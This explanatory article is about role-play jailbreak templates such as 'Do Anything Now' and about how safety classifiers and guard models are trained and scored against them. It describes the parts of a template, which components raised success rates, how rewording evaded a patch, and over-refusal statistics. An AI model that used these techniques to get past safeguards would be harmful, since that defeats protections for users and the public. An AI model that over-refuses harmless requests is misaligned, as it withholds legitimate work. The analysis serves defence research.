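# Role-play jailbreak prompts such as "Do Anything Now" as test and training data for safety classifiers

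## The "Do Anything Now" template and how safety classifiers work

Developers train chat models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Many of the earliest and most widely copied jailbreaks rely on role-play. The user tells the model to act as a character who has no rules, then asks that character the question. The best known is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which spread from Reddit in the winter of 2022–23.

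A jailbreak template is a text that people can save, share and reuse with different requests. The request inserted into it is the payload. A payload is called a direct request when sent alone and a wrapped request when sent inside a template. The payload can be harmless, as when someone asks a model to play a pirate or wizard and help with homework. A safety filter therefore has to distinguish harmless role-play requests from harmful ones.

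### What refusal training teaches

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which means showing it prompts together with the answers they want and adjusting it until those answers become more probable. To teach it to refuse, they include harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

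The boundary that a model learns this way depends heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same pyrotechnic details. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. OpenAI therefore based GPT-5's safety training on the answer instead of the request. The reward is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. In principle this should also help against role-play, which changes the request but not the harm in the answer. But the prompts in the paper's comparison came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which is a different test from a template written to break the model.

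No known training method fully solves the problem either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three open models. No method met all three of the study's goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and refusal that developers can correct with small edits.

The word "jailbreak" comes from software security, where it means removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot jailbreak as a prompt *p* that gets a model to answer *p + q* when it would refuse the query *q* alone. They trace the weakness to a conflict between two aims that developers build into the same model. The model is meant to follow the user's instructions but also to decline some of them, and a jailbreak prompt exploits that conflict. The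 programmer Simon Willison noted in December 2022 that jailbreaking differs a little from prompt injection. Prompt injection exploits applications that paste untrusted text into a trusted prompt, whereas in a jailbreak the user talks to the model directly.

### The parts of a role-play template

A full role-play template has five parts: a character for the model to play, often another AI with its own name; a claim that the rules do not apply to this character; pressure to stay in role, through reminders, penalties or a ban on refusing; a required format for the answer, such as a label with the character's name or a minimum of detail; and a slot for the payload, usually at the end. Many real templates lack one or two of these parts.

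Some of these parts matter more than others. Yu and colleagues took the most effective of the 448 prompts they had collected, which featured an amoral AI character, and altered its components one at a time. Renaming the character made little difference. Deleting either the statements about the character's lawlessness or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. Removing the demand for detail lowered the success rate only slightly, but the models' answers were less detailed. The test covered one prompt, used for misinformation requests on models from 2023, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is a problem for filters that look for names such as "DAN", because users can easily change the name.

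### Where DAN came from

The first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its writer was Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave The Washington Post only his first name (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). He had seen other users make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a sneering teenager. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reported that he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt and meant the character to be neutral, while others on the forum were building deliberately "evil" versions.

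Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked reliably. They suspected that OpenAI was blocking it, but the company declined to comment to The Washington Post. Users responded by writing new, numbered versions. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates version 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and version 5.0 to 4 February. Version 5.0, which went viral, added a rule that the character lost points for slipping out of role and died at zero. The threat was empty, but it seemed to bring ChatGPT back into character. By then, a website called Jailbreak Chat, whose founder Fortune (2023) interviewed that April, was also collecting prompts from Reddit and other forums and letting visitors add their own and vote on which ones worked.

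Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced the original prompt and its near copies through a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts. Their earliest example dates from 8 January 2023, after Walker's post, probably because their jailbreak prompts from the main ChatGPT forum begin only in February. A month after that first example, variants were appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord. These prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to continued patching.

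The exact wording of the 2023 prompts is now mostly of historical interest. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models for the safety organisation FAR.AI. They adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected providers to patch whatever circulates widely. Role-play, which carries over to new prompts better than the original wording does, was one of many techniques in their tests. In July 2026 they found no jailbreak that worked across a whole domain of misuse for two of the four flagship models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

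### Role-play among the other attack mechanisms

An attack mechanism is the way a prompt tries to get past safeguards, whatever its topic. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort these mechanisms into seven families. To see the mechanisms in use, they gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them.

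| Family | What the prompt does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or an imaginary setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, pleads or threatens | 250 | 14.4% |
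| Data poisoning | Plants misleading material earlier in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the spelling, script or language | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims a special mode or authority | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

The counts add up to far more than 1,364 because most conversations mixed several families, so no row shows the effect of one family alone. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 attempts, or 31.8%. This observed rate is roughly double the rate for impersonation in general, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%.

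Persona, fictional framing and claimed privilege are three jailbreak techniques that are easy to confuse. A persona prompt asks the model to answer as a character with different rules. Fictional framing presents the answer as a line in a story or a move in a game, which supposedly nobody will act on. Claimed privilege is a statement that someone with authority has switched off the model's restrictions, and it can be used without a persona. A single template can use all three by inventing a world, placing an unrestricted AI in it and announcing that a developer has unlocked that AI.

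Researchers disagree on how to categorize role-play jailbreaks. Giarrusso and colleagues put persona and fiction in one family and privilege in another. Yu and colleagues use one category for prompts that ask a model to simulate a more privileged version of itself or another AI, and a second for ordinary characters and imagined scenarios. Those two categories hold 359 of their 448 prompts, so by either scheme role-play in the broad sense made up most of what people were sharing. Shen and colleagues describe the earliest version of DAN as a character plus constant repetition that the rules don't bind it, while Giarrusso and colleagues label DAN prompts as fictional framing combined with goal conflict. These disagreements carry over into the training labels of any classifier trained to identify the jailbreak mechanism.

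### Two defences, and how they differ

A jailbreak template has to get past up to two defenses. The first is the chat model's own tendency to refuse, which it learned in the training described above. The second is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels the user's prompt, the chat model's response, or both as safe or unsafe. If the guard model labels either one unsafe, the application shows a stock refusal, and the user may not be able to tell which defense blocked the request.

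In *SoK*, a survey of such guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether they act before the prompt reaches the chat model, while the model is working, or after it has produced a response. They count an attack as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the chat model produces something harmful. A test of either defence alone is therefore a poor measure of the two combined, because it overstates the danger whenever the other would have stopped the attack.

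A classifier that checks the prompt has to find the harmful request inside several hundred words of role-play instructions. A classifier that checks the response can assess what the model wrote, in character or not, but only after the model has written it. Both usually work from a list of harm categories, such as violent crime or hate. Role-play is not a harm category, which is one reason these templates can go undetected.

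### What a guard model takes in and puts out

Many later guard models followed the design of Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues released at Meta in 2023. It is a language model of modest size, fine-tuned on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with the rest kept for evaluation. Its input has four parts: guidelines that define the harm categories, an instruction on whether to judge the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the format for the verdict. Because the guidelines are part of the input, a developer can swap in another policy without retraining the model.

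The first line of the guard's output is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, with the code for criminal planning.

The guard's one-word verdict is based on the probability it assigned to that first word. A developer can set a threshold on this probability. A low threshold makes the guard flag more content, both harmful and harmless.

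Newer guards return more than a binary verdict. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reserves for responses that are not openly harmful but could become risky depending on context or audience. When it checks a response, Qwen3Guard also reports whether the chat model refused. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a streaming variant that updates its verdict with each new token (a word or word fragment). Some of the guards described in *TRACE* (2026) add a numerical safety score or a written explanation. These extra outputs are useful in a product, but they make guards harder to compare. For example, Qwen3Guard's scores depend on whether the evaluator counts "controversial" as unsafe.

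### Keeping score

The usual measure for a chat model is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. It needs a baseline, because models answer some harmful questions without a jailbreak template. Shen and colleagues also asked each model their forbidden questions without a template, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them. The measure also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. Shen and colleagues count a response as a success only if it actually answers the question, while Yu and colleagues count anything short of a refusal, including vague and useless replies.

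For a guard, every test item falls into one of four boxes. A harmful item that it flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it lets through is a false negative (FN). A harmless item that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it lets through is a true negative (TN). The standard measures are ratios of these:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): of the items flagged, the share that were harmful.
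- Recall = TP / (TP + FN): of the harmful items, the share flagged.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN): of the harmless items, the share flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): the harmonic mean of the first two, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful prompts, 90 wrapped in role-play templates and 10 direct, and 100 harmless prompts, all direct, such as requests for recipes or emails and questions about renewable energy. Guard A flags every prompt that uses a template, whatever its payload. Guard B, which is meant to classify the payload itself, catches 80 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones.

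Then the testers replace 50 of the harmless prompts with harmless requests inside the same templates. Guard A flags all 50. Suppose Guard B still makes 5 mistakes.

| Test set | Guard | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmless wrapped requests | A | 90 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 94.7 |
| No harmless wrapped requests | B | 80 | 5 | 94.1% | 80% | 5% | 86.5 |
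| 50 harmless wrapped requests | A | 90 | 50 | 64.3% | 90% | 50% | 75.0 |
| 50 harmless wrapped requests | B | 80 | 5 | 94.1% | 80% | 5% | 86.5 |

Guard A easily wins on the first test set, with no false positives. But it has learned to detect role-play framing, and nothing in that test could reveal this. Its score drops to 75.0 on the second set, and even that overstates its ability, because a guard that flagged all 200 prompts would score 66.7.

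Real evaluations have this gap. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, and its detection rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0% when its instructions included their taxonomy. But all 91 conversations in that test were successful jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. They defend the focus on recall by arguing that a missed attack is worse than a needless block. That may be right for one message, but harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks across a service, so most of the blocks users see would be needless.

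Harmless role-play is also common enough to matter. Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories. Some newer tests therefore include harmless role-play prompts. For example, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) used a model to generate harmless requests in role-play form. However, its sample for the generator is an admissions officer under threat who wants to know how to identify applicants' race, which not everyone would consider harmless.

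Even when a test includes harmless wrapped requests, their share of the total affects the measured precision. *CT0* (2026), on a cybersecurity model with a request filter, used 2,000 harmful wrapped requests and only 210 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold of the filter's fast first stage from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall from 88.9% to 95.5% and the false positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%. A version that passed doubtful cases to a slower classifier reached 94.4% recall and 98.4% precision, with a false positive rate of 14.8%. The precision was that high mainly because harmful requests outnumbered harmless ones by nearly ten to one. With equal numbers, the same filter would have a precision of about 86%, and if one wrapped request in a hundred were harmful, about 6%.

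The same imbalance can also cause problems in training. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* that a chat model trained on templates only around harmful requests may learn to refuse the template. To prevent this, they put the same seven kinds of wrapper around 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set alone raised refusal of harmful requests in altered forms from 22.1% to 63.6%, but it also raised over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 25.7% to 69.7%. A second method, which also penalises the model for changing its decision when the same request is wrapped differently, raised refusal of the harmful requests to 46.7% and cut over-refusal to 17.4%. On a Llama model, the second method also improved safety, but over-refusal rose from 30.9% to 38.9%.

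## JailbreakHub: 1,405 jailbreak prompts collected from the web

A common source of jailbreak templates for training or testing filters is the collection that Shen and colleagues assembled in 2023 with a framework they called JailbreakHub. Other researchers now use that name for the data too. Shen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of in-the-wild prompts, which ordinary users wrote and shared. Earlier work had mostly looked at fewer than 100 prompts from a single source, or had generated attacks automatically.

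Sources give different totals because the study grew. Shen and colleagues' first version, posted in August 2023, covered 6,387 prompts from a six-month period. The version they published at the CCS security conference in 2024 covers 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, and they count 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

### Where the prompts came from

The researchers collected prompts from 14 sources. Reddit and Discord users shared prompts in a standard format, so the researchers extracted them with a script and checked the results by hand. The method for identifying jailbreak prompts varied by source.

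| Platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks | What made a prompt count as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 1,055 | 425 | A tag on the post, or the forum's purpose |
| Discord | 6 chat servers | 1,106 | 469 | Tags such as "jailbreak" or "bypass" |
| Websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, Jailbreak Chat | 12,763 | 509 | A tag, a keyword, or the site's purpose |
| Open datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 | Two researchers read the prompts |
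| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 | |

On Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, the researchers collected only posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks, so all 176 prompts from it count as jailbreaks. On AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of prompts, 25 of 3,930 count because the word "jailbreak" appears in their title, description or text. The overall share of 9.3% therefore reflects which pages the researchers chose to collect, and is weak evidence of how common jailbreaks were among ChatGPT users.

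Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts posted them for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Until August 2023, most jailbreak prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three quarters came from websites, mainly FlowGPT, where users were starting to offer a prompt bundled with a model as a ready-made service.

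The collection probably misses some prompts. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments suggest the delay occurred because users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues could see this only because they had joined those Discord servers.

### What a "jailbreak" tag establishes

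A tag shows that whoever posted the prompt considered it a jailbreak or wanted people looking for jailbreaks to find it. It doesn't show whether the prompt works, which commenters under these posts often discussed. An untagged prompt may still be a jailbreak, since AIPRM jailbreaks whose authors avoided the word would have counted as regular prompts.

To check the tags, three people independently labelled 200 regular prompts and 200 jailbreak prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.925 out of a possible 1. If their labels split about evenly, any two of them agreed on roughly 96% of the prompts. So people who read these prompts can agree on what a jailbreak is, but the study doesn't report how often their labels matched the original tags.

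For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried to train a detector on JailbreakHub's data. They removed duplicates from the 3,219 prompts listed as jailbreaks and sorted the remaining 2,674. Only about a third were jailbreak templates, of which 866 were reusable, with an empty slot for a payload, and 72 already held one. They discarded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT, as role-play stories that served a single purpose, typically explicit content. The rest included harmful questions with no jailbreak around them, harmless prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt. Piet and colleagues don't explain why they started with more than twice as many prompts as the 1,405, so the one-third share may not hold for that smaller set.

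A detector trained on the raw tags could learn that explicit stories are jailbreaks. It would also see few harmful requests, because most of the templates have no request filled in. A guard model that works from harm categories can reasonably classify these empty templates as safe, which affects how to interpret later guard models' scores on this collection. Piet and colleagues filled each template with a different harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

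They also replaced JailbreakHub's regular prompts with 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. They argued that prompt-sharing forums are full of role-play and world-building and don't represent normal use. The change made the harmless data more realistic, but probably also easier to classify, because it removed many of the ordinary prompts that most resemble jailbreaks.

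### 131 families of wording

Shen and colleagues next grouped the 1,405 prompts by how similar their texts were. They calculated similarity scores from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their score was above 0.5, which produced about 4,500 links among nearly a million possible pairs. An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups then divided the prompts into 131 communities. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the number doesn't depend much on the algorithm, though a different threshold could change it.

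Eleven of the communities have nine or more prompts. These large communities reached seven sources on average and lasted 208 days, while the small ones typically reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The researchers named each large community after reading its prompts. "Basic" contains the original DAN and its close variants. "Advanced" prompts are more than twice as long and claim that a special developer mode is on. "Opposite" prompts set up two characters, one of whom contradicts the other's normal answers, while "Virtualization" prompts put all their instructions inside a fictional world. "Exception" prompts claim that the usual rules don't apply to the conversation, and "Narrative" prompts demand the answer as a story.

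Edit distance measures differences in wording, so each community is a group of near copies, and the same tactic can appear in several communities. For example, "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic keywords of four of the 11 large communities. A random split into training and test prompts will put near copies in both sets, so a classifier's test score will partly measure memorisation. Developers can avoid this by keeping each community entirely in one set.

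The researchers' map of prompts by meaning placed most jailbreaks beside ordinary prompts about games and stories. To make it, they used a model to convert each prompt into 384 numbers, then reduced those to two dimensions for plotting. They read the ordinary prompts near the jailbreaks and found that many were requests for ChatGPT to play a character. They concluded that a detector based on meaning would have trouble telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

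The map doesn't quite support that conclusion, because reducing 384 numbers to two discards a lot of information, and a trained classifier might separate groups that overlap on the page. Piet and colleagues later trained a detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. But those harmless prompts came from WildChat, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier can tell a jailbreak from the role-play prompts near it on the map.

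### How the test set reached 107,250 prompts

To measure whether the templates worked, Shen and colleagues needed payloads. They took 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time, leaving out child sexual abuse, and asked GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each that it could not answer under the policy. They then checked that the questions fitted their scenarios. From each of the 11 large communities they chose five templates: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the others, and two at random. They put every question into every template and asked it five times:

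13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 communities × 5 templates = 107,250

The total comes from 390 questions and 55 templates, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Asking each question five times with the same template shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but adds no new kinds of attack.

The six models produced too many responses to read by hand, so the researchers had ChatGLM, a small open model and one of the six being tested, decide whether each response answered the question. They gave it 15 worked examples and compared its verdicts with their own on 400 responses. Its verdicts agreed with theirs 89.8% of the time, with a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 92.4%. These figures imply that it wrongly counted about one in seven non-answers as successes.

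### How often the templates worked

| Model | Direct requests | Wrapped requests, average | Most effective template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

GPT-4 was the stronger model, but it was no more resistant to the templates than GPT-3.5. Five of the 55 templates had an attack success rate above 95% on both models. Obscure templates worked nearly as well as famous ones. On GPT-3.5, 129 templates from outside the large communities had an average success rate of 64.4%, and 16 of them exceeded 95%. Longer templates didn't work significantly better than shorter ones.

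Jailbreak prompts raised the ASR most in scenarios where the models usually refused direct requests. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than one in seven direct requests in each of six scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy. Adding jailbreak prompts raised its average ASR from 9% to 60% across those six, but only from 69% to 76% across the other seven. GPT-4's average rose from 13% to 55% in the first six and from 71% to 80% in the rest. The overall increase of 27.5 points on GPT-3.5 therefore understates the effect of jailbreak prompts where the model had a real safeguard.

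Political lobbying is the clearest case of a scenario with no safeguard. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of those questions when asked directly, but only 89.6% when they were placed inside a jailbreak template. In one example, the model wrote a series of campaign emails when asked directly, but with a template it declined in character, on the grounds that writing campaign emails was not the character's purpose.

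Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, reviewed these questions when building their own benchmark. They dropped the lobbying, government and legal-advice categories because models almost always answered those questions without a jailbreak. They also removed duplicates, questions that any of nine current models readily answered, and questions nobody could answer, such as one asking whether the user's symptoms mean cancer without listing any symptoms. They kept 35 of the original 390. They were pooling several datasets, so some of the questions they cut were near copies rather than bad questions. Still, much of the original set consisted of requests that models had no particular tendency to refuse.

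The yes-or-no judge is another weak point because it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on a model already trained not to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers in this one. Shen and colleagues did guard against the crudest form of this problem by counting vague descriptions as failures.

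The choice of judge can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by testing eight attacks on three open models. One attack, DeepInception, is a template that sets the request inside a science-fiction story. Its success rate was 66% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 37% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the response was, and zero when they used a classifier trained on human preferences. They don't establish which judge was right. JailbreakHub's 68.5% is best read as one judge's estimate, and comparisons between its own conditions are safer than comparisons with other studies.

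### Three filters from 2023

Shen and colleagues also put three external filters around GPT-3.5, an early test of separate classifiers against role-play templates. OpenAI's moderation endpoint sorts a response into 11 categories, such as violence and hate. Together's OpenChatKit moderation model grades the question and the response on a scale from casual to "needs intervention". The jailbreak check in Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails uses a second language model, here another copy of GPT-3.5, to determine whether the question breaks the rules. The table gives the fall in ASR in percentage points.

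| Filter | What it checks | Direct requests | All templates | Most effective template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Response | 0.2 | 9.1 | 43.1 |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | Question and response | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Question | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The average ASR was 68.5% to begin with, and even the best of the three stopped only about one successful attack in seven. This is partly because the forbidden questions included topics such as tax advice, which a filter for violence and hate isn't designed to block. OpenAI's endpoint did better on topics it was designed for, cutting ASR by 19.2 points for physical harm and 14.8 for hate speech. It cut ASR by only 4.9 points each for malware and fraud, although both are plainly harmful.

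The endpoint cut the most effective template's success most on health questions, by 83.3 points, followed by legal questions at 70.7 and financial questions at 66.0. When users asked the same questions directly, the endpoint blocked none of the answers, so it was probably reacting to the way the character talked rather than to the subject. Some templates in the collection require profanity in every sentence.

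Shen and colleagues' toxicity scores fit this explanation. More than 22% of the answers to the "Toxic" community's templates counted as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the "Basic" community, which includes DAN. A filter that relies on offensive language would catch a character that swears but miss a polite one with the same instructions. It would be just as likely to flag a rude but medically harmless answer about joint pain.

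The test has nothing to say about false positives, because it reports only how far each filter reduced successful attacks.

### The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing the model. Shen and colleagues tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using templates from the large communities and the sample from the smaller ones.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Direct requests | Large communities | Smaller communities |
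|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Between June and November the jailbreak templates stopped working, but the model still answered direct requests as often as before. If it had become more careful about harmful content, it would normally have refused more direct requests too. By November it was much more likely to answer a forbidden question asked directly than one placed inside a jailbreak template.

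When the researchers put harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, into the templates that had stopped working, the model refused those too. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the templates, much as Guard A in the earlier example flagged the wrapper regardless of the payload. Rewording the templates weakened this protection.

Refusing a well-known jailbreak template outright hardly affects ordinary users, since few people need DAN for harmless tasks such as arithmetic. The safeguard would affect them much more if it also refused ordinary role-play, such as playing a wizard or simulating a job interview, but Shen and colleagues report no test of this on this version. Three templates from the smaller communities also still had an ASR above 80% despite the safeguard.

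The 10.3% average can also understate the risk from users who ask repeatedly, because it is a rate per answer. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried five times could succeed up to 42% of the time, and less often if some combinations of template and question never worked. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a template. When they sent each request once, the language model that scored the answers marked none as successful. When they sent each one 100 times, it marked at least one answer as successful for half of the requests.

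### How well the collection has aged

Shen and colleagues planned to update the data twice a year, but a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, still lists December 2023 as the data's end date. The prompts were also written mostly for one family of products. On FlowGPT, where users had to name a target model, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5.

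Evidence on whether such prompts still work is mixed for the models that came soon afterwards. *Evaluating the Universality of 'Do Anything Now' Jailbreak Prompts* (Nabavirazavi, Zad and Iyengar, 2025) reports that basic jailbreak prompts had an ASR above 50% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.3% from November 2023, although different prompts, model versions or judges could explain the gap. The evidence is clearer for 2026 models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks with fixed text succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Those attacks were not JailbreakHub's prompts, but they share the same main limitation, which is that they do not adapt to the model's replies.

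Detectors also become less accurate over time. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data, from early 2023. Without retraining, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, kept the rate at about 0.3% with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the templates changed slowly, but real templates may change faster than this data suggests. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 templates on Jailbreak Chat, which the researchers sampled according to how users were voting at the time.

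Retraining on 2023 prompts helped very little against automatically generated attacks. The updated detector caught 10% of the successful prompts generated by AutoDAN and 14% of those generated by GCG. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that doesn't depend on recognising the wording. When a prompt leads to a harmful answer, the system replaces the request inside it with each of ten known harmful requests in turn and counts how many kinds of harm the answers contain. A reusable template produces many kinds, whereas a story written for one purpose tends to produce the same kind each time. This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG ones. Because it works only after the model has given a harmful answer, it is better suited to finding new templates than to blocking them.

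Role-play has stayed in use longer than the prompts in the collection. In the 2025 experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues, students attacking a small Italian model combined role-play with other techniques 331 times, more than any other technique. In 240 of those cases, they asked the model to play another AI.

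## Harm categories in Llama Guard, and guards with a separate jailbreak label

The policy given to Llama Guard is a list of harm categories, none of which mentions role-play or any other attack mechanism. Several later guards add a separate label for jailbreaks. This label can catch jailbreak templates that the harm categories miss, but it can also flag harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

### From six categories to fourteen

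Inan and colleagues gave the first Llama Guard six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each covers statements that encourage a type of harm or could help someone carry it out. Criminal planning includes crimes that fit none of the other five categories, such as theft and arson. Of the 6,769 harmful prompts in the data, 3,915 are in criminal planning and only 89 are in suicide and self-harm.

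The prompts were opening messages from a 2022 Anthropic dataset. An internal Llama model wrote the responses, and Meta's red team labelled the prompts and responses. *DecipherGuard* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that this data contained no jailbreak attacks.

Developers can give Llama Guard their own list of harm categories, so it has to judge a text only against the categories on that list. Inan and colleagues trained it to do this by editing the training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the text did not violate and kept the verdict. In others, they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". For example, a request for help with a theft becomes a "safe" example when the list covers only sexual content and self-harm. This makes the guard adaptable, but it also trains it to label as safe any harm that its list omits.

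Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. The 12-billion-parameter model checks text and images against fourteen categories. Meta based these on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose own benchmark separates hazards from attacks. In the model card, which NVIDIA hosts, every category describes a type of response, such as one that helps someone commit a violent crime. Only the fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, concerns attacks on a computer system, such as breaking out of the environment where a model runs code. Meta refers developers to a separate classifier, Prompt Guard 2, for detecting prompt attacks.

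### How a template gets past the list

The argument that templates evade such a list has four steps:

1. Harm categories name harmful content, meaning what a text asks for, describes or encourages.
2. A jailbreak template describes how the model should behave: which character to play, which rules to drop and how to format the answer.
3. A template with an empty slot therefore fits no category, and a guard that follows its list should call it safe.
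4. A template with a harmful payload does fit a category, but most of its text has nothing to do with the harm.

If this is right, a category guard will correctly pass empty templates as "safe", but it will also pass some wrapped harmful requests by mistake. The table gives the correct harm label and attack label for each case.

| Prompt | Harm label | Attack label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, no template | Safe | No attack |
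| Harmful request, no template | Unsafe, plus its category | No attack |
| Harmless request in a jailbreak template | Safe | Attack |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak template | Unsafe, plus its category | Attack |
| Jailbreak template with an empty slot | Safe | Attack |

Ordinary role-play, such as asking a pirate for homework help, belongs in the first row because it doesn't try to switch off any rules.

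A guard that returns a single verdict has to merge the two columns, and neither verdict suits the third and fifth rows. Counting them as unsafe makes the guard block harmless requests, while counting them as safe leaves it unable to report an attack until someone adds a harmful payload.

Step 3 has exceptions. A template whose character must insult a minority in every answer fits the hate category even if the template contains no request. But there is no reason for a category guard to flag a polite character such as the original DAN.

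Step 4 is more open to challenge because it is a prediction about how classifiers behave and doesn't follow from the categories. Unlike encoding, role-play leaves the harmful request in plain words. One harmful sentence is enough to violate a category, however much harmless text surrounds it, so a good classifier should detect the request for malware at the end of a DAN prompt, as a person would.

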